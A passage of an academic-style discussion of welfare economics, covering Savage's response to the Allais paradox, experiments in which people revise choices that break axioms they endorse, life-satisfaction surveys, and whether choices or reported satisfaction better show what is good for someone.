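| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4, so Savage decided that they were irrelevant. On the other 11 tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. Anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should therefore prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

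Many people seem to agree with Savage on reflection. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment (*When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022), participants first said which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with an incentive to answer truthfully. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to fit the axiom.

The violation of an axiom the person accepts is better support for calling a choice a mistake than an economist's opinion, because the standard is the person's own. But the violation shows only that two choices conflict, and Savage could have satisfied his axiom by changing either one. Reflection may also create a new preference, so a revised choice does not always reveal what someone wanted all along.

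Reports of well-being come closest to measuring how someone's life is going. Some surveys ask people how satisfied they are with life as a whole, and others ask them to rate how they felt during each part of the previous day. But as Infante and colleagues point out, when people judge their lives, they give extra weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about, so an earlier question in the survey can affect the answer.

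Hersch uses satisfaction surveys to argue against Hausman. Platitudes may support the claim that people generally choose well, but they also support the claim that people generally know whether they are satisfied. The evidential view therefore supports using both choices and surveys, and it gives no reason to favor choices when the two disagree. Hersch seems right that the view has no general rule for such disagreements, but an analyst can still ask which of the conditions has failed in a particular case.

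Suppose people who move to a richer neighbourhood become less satisfied because they now compare themselves with wealthier neighbours. Kőszegi and Rabin offer two explanations for the move. People may mistakenly expect to keep comparing themselves with their old neighbours. Or they may foresee the envy but move because it would bother them even more to base their decisions on envy.

Researchers could ask people before they move how satisfied they expect to be with their lives, and ask a year later how satisfied they are. If the movers expected to be as satisfied as before but became less satisfied, their choice rested on a wrong forecast, and the later survey is the better guide to whether the move was good for them. If they correctly predicted the drop, whether the move was good for them depends on whether there is more to a good life than feeling satisfied with it.
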